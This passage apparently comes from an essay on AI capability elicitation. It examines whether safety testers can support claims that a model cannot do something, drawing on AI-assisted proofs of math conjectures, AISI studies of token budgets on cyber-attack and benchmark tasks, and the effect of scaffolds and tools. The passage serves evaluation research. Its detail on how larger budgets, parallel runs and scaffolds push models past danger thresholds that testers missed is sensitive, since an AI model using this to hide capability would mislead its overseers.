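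The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the result from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, gives a detailed second-hand account by a writer who read the whole transcript. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them. According to the essay, Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model's real impact was to shift the intelligence curve and make such discoveries easier.

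Brown's reply is compatible with Ma's result. Brown's point is that the new model succeeds more often under the same plain strategy, which is a comparison of P(m, s, t). Ma's result is about C(m, t, S), the best that the older model can do under any strategy in S. Two models can have the same maximum even if one needs far less help to reach it. An inability claim concerns the maximum, so a claim that GPT-5.5 Pro could not disprove the conjecture would have been false from the day the model was released, provided that S included prompts like Ma's.

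### What the hints were worth

Ma's first hint offered encouragement, but it also implied that the problem was solvable and that the conjecture was false, though most experts had believed it true. Nobody outside OpenAI could truthfully have written the hint before the announcement.

But a prompt doesn't have to be true. A tester in April could have told the model in one run that someone had proved the conjecture, and in another that someone had disproved it. This would have taken twice as much computation and required no knowledge of the answer. Asking for profound ideas added no information, but choosing one to expand may have, if Ma chose it with OpenAI's proof in mind. The essay notes that a program could pursue every idea in turn. In general, if a hint picks one of k options, a tester can try all k instead, using up to k times as much computation. With two directions and five ideas, doing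 without Ma's hints would take at most ten times as much computation.

Knowing which problem to try probably helped more. When Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a benchmark from Erdős's questions, Bloom's website listed 652 as open. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that the reasoning behind the unit distance proof used at most 2 million tokens, which would cost $540 at GPT-5.5 Pro's price. At that rate, one attempt to prove and one attempt to disprove each of the 652 problems would cost about $700,000, and trying five ideas in each direction would cost about $3.5 million. The estimate is rough because Rybin guessed that the published summary was a twentieth of the full reasoning, and because it covers one successful run and no failed ones. A large developer could still pay for that search, but someone who already knew which problem to try, and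 how, would need only a few hundred dollars.

Safety testers have less of this problem because they usually know which tasks worry them. But they face it again when the task is to find a flaw in any of thousands of programs, because an attacker needs only one flaw. The Intrinsic Perspective makes a similar comparison with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability made headlines in April 2026. According to the essay, existing models could reproduce Anthropic's main example of a new exploit once people searched the code thoroughly enough.

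Ma's exchange is one success without a reported failure rate, and the essay does not mention whether the model could search the web. The closest thing to a controlled replication concerns a related problem. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that, for any finite set A of numbers, at least one of the set of all sums of two members and the set of all products of two members must have close to |A|² different members. Inspired by the unit distance result, four mathematicians soon disproved this for the real numbers.

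Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, gave the problem to a version of the model released before that disproof, with all tools and web search turned off. Three prompts asked for a plan, then a proof, then a critical review. The model produced a correct proof in seven of eight trials, using about 132,000 reasoning tokens per trial on average. In the eighth, it started with a bad plan and did not reach a proof, but it correctly reported the gap in its argument. The proofs differed from one another. Two avoided a central ingredient of the human proof, which makes it hard to argue that the model was reciting something it had seen.

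Huang told the model that the theorem was true and that mathematicians had accepted it. Like the unit distance hint, this reveals whether to look for a proof or a disproof, and Huang notes that attempting each separately would remove that advantage for about twice the computation. That estimate doesn't account for the reassurance that the problem had been solved. A model that believes a problem is open may give up sooner, and Huang didn't test this by repeating the trials without the reassurance. With that reservation, the experiment is strong evidence that a public model could do this task with plain prompts before any human had done it.

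One attempt on the same problem used a strategy that didn't exist when GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Sébastien Bubeck published a transcript in which the prompt contained the new unit distance proof and an instruction to use the same approach. Huang calls this a substantial mathematical hint, and nobody could have tested it before May 20. The same could happen with a dangerous task if someone published a new attack technique that an old model could adapt. However, Huang's trials succeeded without the proof, though including it may have made the task easier.

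### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI released the full prompt for its second famous result of the summer, a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. A graph is a set of points with lines, or edges, between some of them, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. In the 1970s, several mathematicians conjectured that every graph without a bridge has a list of closed loops in which each edge appears exactly twice. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026), which explains the proof to mathematicians, credits it to GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced the proof in July, around the model's public release.

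The prompt appears in OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*, which names the model as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. It starts with exact definitions and tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. It rules out partial progress and lists unacceptable results, such as a proof for special kinds of graphs or a reduction to another unproved conjecture.

Most of the remaining text is about managing a team of agents, of which the model may run up to 64 at once under the direction of a root agent. The agents must begin with substantially different approaches, and most of them must not learn which approach is currently favored, so that they don't all converge on one attractive but incomplete idea. The root agent keeps a register of approaches grouped by mathematical idea rather than by wording. If an approach stalls at a missing step as hard as the original conjecture,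 the root agent marks it as blocked and reopens it only for a new mechanism.

Other agents try to find errors in every candidate proof. OpenAI gave them a list of likely ones, including an edge that appears in the wrong number of loops, a reduction that creates a bridge, and circular use of a statement equivalent to the conjecture. Agents have to return concrete results instead of status reports. If the first wave fails, the root agent must launch another, and it has to work for at least eight hours before it considers giving up. The model may search the web for standard background, but not for a solution or to check whether the conjecture is still open.

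In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that most of the prompt serves to make the model put in the necessary effort. The prompt's wording supports his reading. The instruction to assume a proof exists picks a direction, but OpenAI could only guess that it was the right one, and a second run could have assumed a counterexample. The list of likely errors reflects some knowledge of graph theory but contains no step of the proof. The proof was short and, according to the magazine, mainly combined methods that people had already tried.

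The methods in the prompt were also already known. On May 29, about six weeks before the announcement, Rybin listed four ways to use more computation on a proof: reason for longer, run parallel copies, alternate between generating and checking, and assign different research directions. OpenAI's prompt uses all four. A careful tester with software that lets one model direct dozens of others could have written a similar prompt in June.

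OpenAI wrote the prompt for its own model, so the case provides no evidence that outsiders find strategies that a developer's testers miss. It is also limited evidence that the result depended on the strategy, because the published document contains one successful prompt and no results from plainer ones. The model might have found the proof after a one-line request, or OpenAI might have tried dozens of prompts before this one worked. Finding out which instructions mattered would require an ablation, which means removing them one at a time and repeating the test. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that mathematicians should have to publish the prompts and exact software behind results like this, which current norms do not require. OpenAI met part of that standard by publishing the prompt, but without a record of any failed prompts, readers can learn little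 about how hard the search was.

OpenAI says in its safety report on GPT-5.5 that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with parallel computation, and that it generally treats safety results for the plain version as strong proxies for Pro. It tests Pro separately in certain cases. The proxy works if parallel computation adds little on the task being tested. Ma and Huang both used Pro, and neither reported how the plain version would have done, so their results don't show whether the parallel computation mattered.

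### More of the known or something new

Other attempts on the unit distance conjecture also relied on parallel work and persistence. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, an Anthropic team gave the problem to separate copies of Claude Code running Mythos, had one copy summarize their ideas, and passed the summary to more copies. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged the resulting proof a bit worse than OpenAI's, though Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution too.

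In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) ran an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access after OpenAI's announcement. Their scaffold develops many strategies, attacks each one, and carries useful fragments and failed attempts into later rounds. After 15 rounds of exploration, the model reached the central architecture of OpenAI's solution and wrote a 22-page draft. They call the result a draft, so it is weaker evidence than a checked proof, and they chose the problem knowing that a solution existed.

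| Model | Problem | Main features of the strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model | Unit distance | Ordinary tools, much computation | Proof; almost 50% success at best |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (Ma) | Unit distance | Told that a disproof was known; expanded one idea | Proof; success rate unknown |
| Claude Mythos | Unit distance | Separate copies sharing summaries | Proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unit distance | Many strategies over 15 rounds, no internet | Draft with the same central architecture |
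| GPT-5.5 Pro (Huang) | Sum-product | Told that the theorem was true; three plain prompts | Correct proof in 7 of 8 trials |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Cycle double cover | Told to assume a proof; up to 64 agents, at least 8 hours | Proof; failed attempts unknown |

None of these strategies depends on a trick that would have astonished a tester, and some successes took even less ingenuity. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved an Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026), a Fields medalist, reported that the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. He also wrote that he had done nothing clever with the prompts, as The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says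 ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* noted.

The two cases are poor examples of premise 3. The winning strategies consisted of effort, parallel attempts, checking and a willingness to assume success, all of which were available when the models came out. This favors the concentration claim, since a few familiar families would have covered everything in the table. But a developer who knows every useful family can still test too briefly, stopping at one agent and ten minutes when the task needs 64 agents and eight hours.

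Lin and colleagues' benchmark of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science provides a better example of S growing. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of the theorems when asked directly and 54.0% inside their scaffold. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a later model judging by its version number, scored 55.0% in the same scaffold. They then paired the two models. Flash wrote eight critiques of each of Pro's proofs. If Flash rated the proof correct in at least five of them, the system submitted it, and otherwise it submitted Flash's own proof. The pair scored 71.0%.

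Testers who examined Gemini 3.1 Pro before Flash existed could not have run that combination. It beat both models because they tended to fail on different problems, which nobody can measure until both exist. However, the extra 17 points cannot all be credited to the older model, since Flash wrote many of the submitted proofs. A claim that a model cannot do a task has to specify whether S includes partners that can do part of the task themselves. If S includes them, each new model release may make the claim harder to defend for every older model still in use.

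### The missing failures

Publicly reported successes are a biased sample. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, which leaves the total number of attempts unknown. One success is still enough to refute a claim that a model can't do something, but estimating how often later strategies overturn such claims requires counting the failures too.

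Success is rare where researchers have reported every attempt. One team ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and GPT-6 Astra solved two. These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because every proof had to be in Lean, a language that a computer can check, and a model may find an argument it cannot formalize. The benchmark also contains only problems that AI companies had already tried and failed to solve. Even so, the results count against the idea that any model can do anything with the right prompt.

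Rybin put GPT-5.5 Pro's success rate on minor open problems at 0.4% for a single attempt. This could mean that the model can solve 0.4% of the problems and has no chance with the rest. Or it could mean that the model has a 0.4% chance with each problem, in which case 1,000 independent attempts would solve any given one with a probability of 1 − 0.996^1000, or about 98%. The difference matters for all elicitation because repeated attempts would help only in the second case, but one round of single attempts cannot distinguish between the two. Rybin thinks the first explanation is mostly right and that the question needs more experiments.

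Nobody knows the oldest model that could have disproved the unit distance conjecture. The Intrinsic Perspective asks whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3 could have done it, and accepts that some version never could have. A success with an older model would move the date of the capability back, but a failure would not settle it. Comparing models under equal conditions would narrow the range, especially if the comparisons recorded success rates at several levels of computation. The Intrinsic Perspective argues that OpenAI and Anthropic should run such controls on their existing models whenever they present a discovery as evidence of a new capability.

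## The reply that a few families suffice, tested on reasoning and compute

Those mathematical results fit the concentration claim, that a few strategy families yield most of the performance that elicitation can add. Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 on a set of tasks when a tester types only the questions. Letting it reason first adds 25 points, tools add 15 and fine-tuning adds 8. The tester then tries everything else anyone can suggest, from reworded prompts to teams of agents, and gains another 4. Three families supplied 48 of the 52 points that elicitation added, or 92%.

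To state the claim exactly, let b be the score with the plain question, F the best score from any strategy that uses only the named families, and M the best score from any strategy in S. The concentration claim is that the share

(F − b) / (M − b)

is close to 1. A tester who knew that the share was at least r could calculate how much the other strategies might add, because none of them could beat F by more than (F − b)(1 − r)/r. With F = 78, b = 30 and r = 0.9, that is 5.3 points. This is the bound g that premise 4 says testers cannot have, so the reply would succeed if someone could establish r and the tester could find F.

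### Why 92% may not be enough

The tester in the example divided by 52, the gain found so far, because nobody knows M. If someone later discovers a strategy worth another 20 points, the three families' share falls to 48/72, or 67%. A less thorough search that missed the last 4 points would have made the figure look better, because the three families would then have supplied 100% of the gain found.

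A high share can also hide a dangerous result. If the danger threshold is 80, the model is below it with the three families, at 78, and above it once everything else is added, at 82. Testers who stopped at the three families, with 92% of the gain, could wrongly conclude that the model can't reach the threshold. An average score adds to the problem because it doesn't show which tasks the model solved. On a set of 100 tasks, the missing 4 points may be four tasks that the model solves only with the other strategies, and one of them may be the task that worries the testers.

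The claim is also easier to defend when the families are wide. If "scaffolding" counts as one family, it includes every program anyone will ever build around a model, so the share will stay high whatever people invent. But the tester learns nothing from this, because there are far too many scaffolds to test. A family is useful only if it is narrow enough for a tester to find one of its best members with reasonable effort.

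When families interact, the gain measured for each one also depends on the order of the tests. On the practice server, the shell helped only with a higher token limit, so a tester could credit the gain to tools or to compute.

### An early comparison across families

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad comparison of strategy families. Davidson and colleagues sorted techniques into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (generating many answers and picking one) and data for fine-tuning. The techniques had improved scores on different benchmarks, and ten points may be harder to gain on one benchmark than on another, so they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

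To calculate it, they compare the scores of a model trained with compute C with and without the technique. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, on two sets of math problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (weights) more than enlarging it to 540 billion did. The larger version took about nine times as much compute to train, so the gain was about 9.

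| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | None on translation; over 20 on math and factual questions |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on math word problems; over 67 on a letter puzzle |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test |
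| Solution choice | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on math word problems |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two easier tests; over 67 on two harder ones |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, though some techniques needed at least 100 times more compute for each answer.

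These results don't support a claim that one or two families are enough, since every category contained a technique with a large gain somewhere. They are more favorable to a claim that all five are enough. But the categories are wide, and the measure works worst in the widest, scaffolding. A plain language model cannot run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft, so no amount of extra training compute would match the scaffolds that made these tasks possible. Davidson and colleagues left several scaffolds without an estimate because the ratio has no meaning in such cases.

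The individual figures are rough too. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors may have picked benchmarks on which their technique did well. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was smaller. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on a particular test.

They could say even less about combinations of techniques. They suspected that each additional technique adds less, but few papers had measured techniques both separately and together. DeepMind's paper on AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, was one of the few. Its researchers added six techniques in turn to a version with about a billion parameters, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The gain was concentrated in two of the six, both changes to the fine-tuning, which added 3.8 and 1.8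 points. Together that is slightly more than the whole improvement, and the effects of the other four roughly canceled out.

But all six techniques together gave a compute-equivalent gain of only a little over 6. Once they were in place, generating a million candidate answers per problem instead of a thousand gave a gain of more than 100. Anyone who had calculated only each technique's share of the six's combined gain would have missed the largest improvement, which came from changing a number the researchers had held fixed.

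Davidson and colleagues asked for research on whether there is a limit to what all such techniques can add. They suggested that developers could keep a safety buffer until someone finds such a limit. This buffer would be similar to the conservative thresholds that Goemans and colleagues recommend.

### How models absorbed a prompt

Reasoning before answering is the best-documented family. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems before each question, with every step written out, and models then wrote out their own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this raised the largest PaLM model's score from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to a comparison in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022).

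Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked. Three people wrote the example solutions in their own styles, and every version beat ordinary examples by a wide margin. The benefit disappeared when the reasoning was replaced with a row of dots or placed after the answer. The mechanism mattered much more than the wording, which is what a tester would want from a family of strategies. However, the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, so a tester who had tried it on a smaller model would have concluded that it was useless.

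Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked solutions brought the same model to 93.0% and 48.7%. On both tests, the single generic sentence produced about four-fifths of the gain from carefully written examples, but it didn't help with commonsense questions.

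The same results also show how one method's share of the total gain can shrink when a better method is found. Before anyone knew about chain of thought, the standard way to improve a prompt was to include solved examples without the reasoning. On GSM8K, this raised the score from 10.4% to 15.6%, and a tester who knew of no other method would have credited it with all of the gain. Once the examples included the reasoning, those 5.2 points were only 14% of the total gain.

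Scores also varied within the reasoning family. PaLM scored 12.5% on GSM8K with the plain question and 43.0% with Kojima's sentence. When researchers had it produce many chains of reasoning and took the most common answer, it scored 70.1%. A tester who considered the family covered after adding the sentence would have missed that 27-point improvement.

Developers then began to train models to reason without being asked. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason before it answers. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, compared it with earlier models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a plain prompt. Its successor GPT-4 Turbo reached 90.2% with Medprompt, which finds similar solved questions, adds reasoning written by GPT-4, and takes a majority vote over several runs. o1-preview scored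 96.0% with a plain prompt.

Part of that increase must come from other differences between the models. But when Nori and colleagues applied parts of Medprompt to o1-preview, adding solved questions to the prompt as examples lowered its score on MedQA, and a more detailed prompt helped only slightly. The model already reasoned without being prompted to, but taking a majority vote over several runs still helped on every test.

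The same pattern appeared in many other models. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that asking small models to reason step by step made little difference because they often did so anyway, opening their answers with phrases like "Let's break this down into steps." *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) compared GPT-4 with models released over the following nine months and found a significant improvement only when the prompt was a plain question. In the terms used earlier, P rose for the plain strategy while the maximum, C, hardly changed.

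Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that adding worked solutions to an instruction to reason step by step brought no real improvement in mathematics for strong recent models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. In most settings, these models did about as well when the researchers replaced half of the text in the examples with "XXX". Earlier evaluations had found a benefit partly because their software looked for the answer in the wrong place, and the examples led models to put it there. Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained a lot from the examples.

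The old techniques now lower some models' scores. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three mid-sized models on GSM8K. "Let's think step by step" raised the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B from 67.3% to 81.4%, but it added only about 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and for Mathstral, Mistral's mathematics model. Adding human-written example solutions to the prompt lowered Mathstral's score from 83.8% to at most 74.2%. Mistral had reported 77.1% using such examples, so its standard method left an elicitation gap of at least 6.7 points. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a similar reversal. A prompt full of restrictive rules beat a simple step-by-step prompt by about 4 points on GPT-4o, but on GPT-5 it scored 94.00% and the simple prompt scored 96.36%.

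The decline isn't universal. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that examples still improve models trained to reason. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that step-by-step prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found small or negative gains on programming tasks with GPT-4o, but concluded that the techniques can still be crucial for models with less extensive training. A careful tester therefore still has to try the prompt with and without the technique, which takes little effort.

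Absorption supports the concentration claim because it makes the best members of a family easy to find. If a model reasons by default, a plain question already elicits most of what a reasoning prompt could, and a user who discovers a better wording gains little. Developers also have a commercial reason to build valuable techniques into their next model, so testers of that model don't have to search for them. This partly protects against premise 3, but not for models already in use when a technique appears. It also doesn't show how many techniques remain undiscovered.

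It also leaves open how long the model should reason. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt that made reasoning models skip their long deliberation, and ran them several times in parallel. With a similar number of tokens, this usually made at least one right answer more likely. So different members of the family can substitute for one another, and the amount of compute may matter more than the form of the reasoning.

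### More compute on seven benchmarks

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the effect of compute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to 12 models.

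They made three simple changes to the usual way of testing. They raised the token limit, in most cases far above the usual one. They used context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with the model's own summary so the run can continue beyond the context window. And they let the model submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. A run ended early if the model gave three equivalent answers in a row.

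The table shows how scores changed when the token limit rose from the top of its usual range to the study's limit. The gain per tenfold increase is the average gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two limits. A model counts as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase at the study's limit, with or without feedback.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving |
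|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4 of 6 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 2 of 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
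| Capture-the-flag tasks | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | Not compared | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Not compared | 3 of 5 |

TerminalBench gains almost as much as FrontierMath for each tenfold increase in the token limit. Its overall gain looks small only because its usual limit is already close to the study's. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a much larger figure for software, about 25% across the two software benchmarks, because that comparison starts at 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

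Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when models learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they did not. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit to a real user, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, while a user without the answers would have to choose one. The figures with feedback are a better guide to cyber risk than to biological risk, because an attacker trying to break into a server can see whether an attempt has worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks.

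The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On HealthBench, where a higher token limit had made almost no difference, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%. The increase was only 3 points on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did better with a single long run. Testers can therefore vary compute in at least two ways, by changing the length of each run or the number of runs. A tester who changed only the length could see a flat curve on HealthBench and wrongly conclude that compute didn't matter.

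On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than nine in ten unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, even though it had tokens left. More tokens alone would have done little for those runs. A scaffold that pushed the model toward new ideas might have helped, as might a rule that allowed more repetition before ending a run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used one simple scaffold throughout, and therefore describes its results as a conservative lower bound.

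### Cyber tasks above 10 million tokens

The clearest evidence that ordinary token limits are too low comes from cybersecurity. AISI worked on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models. Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of such tests, because models lost track of the task or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onward could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

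About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure on all of them, no matter how many prompts they tried. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million, an increase that could take it past a threshold that matters for a decision about risk.

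If that hypothetical model kept improving at the same rate, about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, it would reach 50% at roughly 660 million tokens. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If the cost grew in proportion, a run of 660 million tokens would cost around $130. The trend can't continue past a 100% success rate, and it may stop much earlier on a task the model can't do.

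Longer attacks need more tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports on seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, that attacked two simulated targets. One was The Last Ones, a company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to steal protected data, and the other was an industrial control system with seven steps. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. The best run on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven, so more tokens didn't make every attack possible.

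Later models finished the company network, but none that AISI tested did so with a budget below 30 million tokens. Two models plateaued on it in the later analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one with few steps left to complete. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with 100 million or more.

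The token budget a model needs seems to depend on how long the task would take a person. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. That minimum was thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour, and billions for tasks that take a week. Individual results vary a lot around this trend, but testers can still use it to spot a budget that is obviously too small. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, so a failure at 2 million tokens is almost no evidence that a model can't complete it.

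A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take humans roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the figure rose to roughly 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the estimated rate of progress over the past year was also about 60% higher with that budget. A budget that was adequate for last year's models may therefore be too small to show much of what newer models can do.

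### A known dial with no visible end

These results are good evidence for the concentration claim. AISI's researchers found large gains in several fields using one plain scaffold and three techniques that anyone could apply, with no clever prompts and nothing designed for a particular benchmark. A tester who knows about test-time compute already knows where to look for much of the missing performance. Compute is also a narrower family than scaffolds, which differ in countless ways, because a token limit is a single number and the tester can plot the score against it.

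The results are much less helpful to a developer who wants to claim that a model can't do something. The bound on g requires F, the best score the named families can produce, and a curve that is still rising doesn't show F. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models' curves were still rising. Where the curves flattened, as on HealthBench, ten short runs did much better than one long one.

Cost is only part of the obstacle. Five runs on each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550 per model. A large developer could afford a hundred times as many tokens, which would cost about $355,000 at the same rate. But the score might still be rising at that budget, and the developer would have to repeat the work for the next model. AISI suggests looking at the cost per success, which falls as the budget grows and then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs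 that have already gone wrong. Stopping at the lowest point is sensible for estimating what an attack would normally cost, but that point isn't a limit on what the model can do, and an attacker with a valuable target may be willing to pay more.

A bounded inability claim is easier to support. If the claim covers only attackers who can spend $1,000 on a target, testers can spend the same amount and try several ways of dividing it between long runs and parallel ones. They then don't have to assume anything about what happens at a billion dollars. Readers can check such a claim only if the testers state their budget, and many don't. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that 42 of 61 sources reporting results on the five main benchmarks gave no token limit.

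In the worked example, the concentration claim can be true even though the inability claim is false. Suppose the tester measured the 25-point gain from reasoning at the usual token limit, and a limit ten times higher would have raised that gain to 37 points, an increase similar to the one on FrontierMath. The three families would then supply 60 of the 64 points gained, or 94% instead of 92%. But the model's best score would be 94 rather than the 82 the tester measured, so a developer with a danger threshold of 90 would have released the model as safe when it could exceed that threshold.

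## How much the choice of tools and scaffold matters

A tester can raise a token limit, but there is no obvious direction in which to change a scaffold. A model's gain from having tools at all is also different from its gain from a better scaffold once it has them. Tools can take a score from near zero to near 100%, but testers know that models need them. The choice of scaffold is a bigger problem for claims that a model can't do a task, because a tester who has built a reasonable scaffold can't easily tell what a different one would have added.

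### A loop, a committee and a plan

Most scaffolds are variations on a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes its reasoning and one action, such as a shell command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next action. The model with the shell worked this way on the practice server.

METR also uses a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before every action, one copy of the model generates strategic advice, several others generate possible actions, and several more compare and rate those actions. Triframe carries out the action with the highest rating. This should help most when a bad action would do serious damage but is easy to recognize in advance, such as an input that would take the practice server offline permanently.

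In a planner-executor scaffold, the model first writes a full plan without using any tools, and a fresh run of the same model then carries it out. A plan can keep a long task on course, but the model has to write it before seeing any results. If the plan for the practice server names the wrong function, the executor may waste its whole budget on that function.

### From no tools to some tools

The best-known gains from tools came in 2024, when Google's Project Naptime raised the share of buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2 that GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 100% over several attempts. In the original test, the model had to read the source code and write an attack without running anything. Naptime gave it a tool for browsing code, a Python interpreter for building precise inputs, and a debugger that showed what the program did with them. An exploit often depends on the exact position of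 a few bytes in memory, which even an expert would struggle to work out without running the program.

Later that year, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, showed that the surrounding program could be very simple. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises at about high-school level. They used a ReAct loop with a planning step, standard tools and multiple attempts. Two earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%.

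Neither result isolates the effect of tools. Naptime also let the model reason at length and try again, and the earlier InterCode-CTF scores came from different models. But both results show that a tester can conclude that a model lacks a skill when it only lacks a tool. Testers of hacking ability now routinely provide a shell, so a competent test today is much less likely to miss a gain as large as Naptime's. Tests could still miss such gains in fields where testers don't yet know which tools matter.

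### A year of scaffold work on GPT-4

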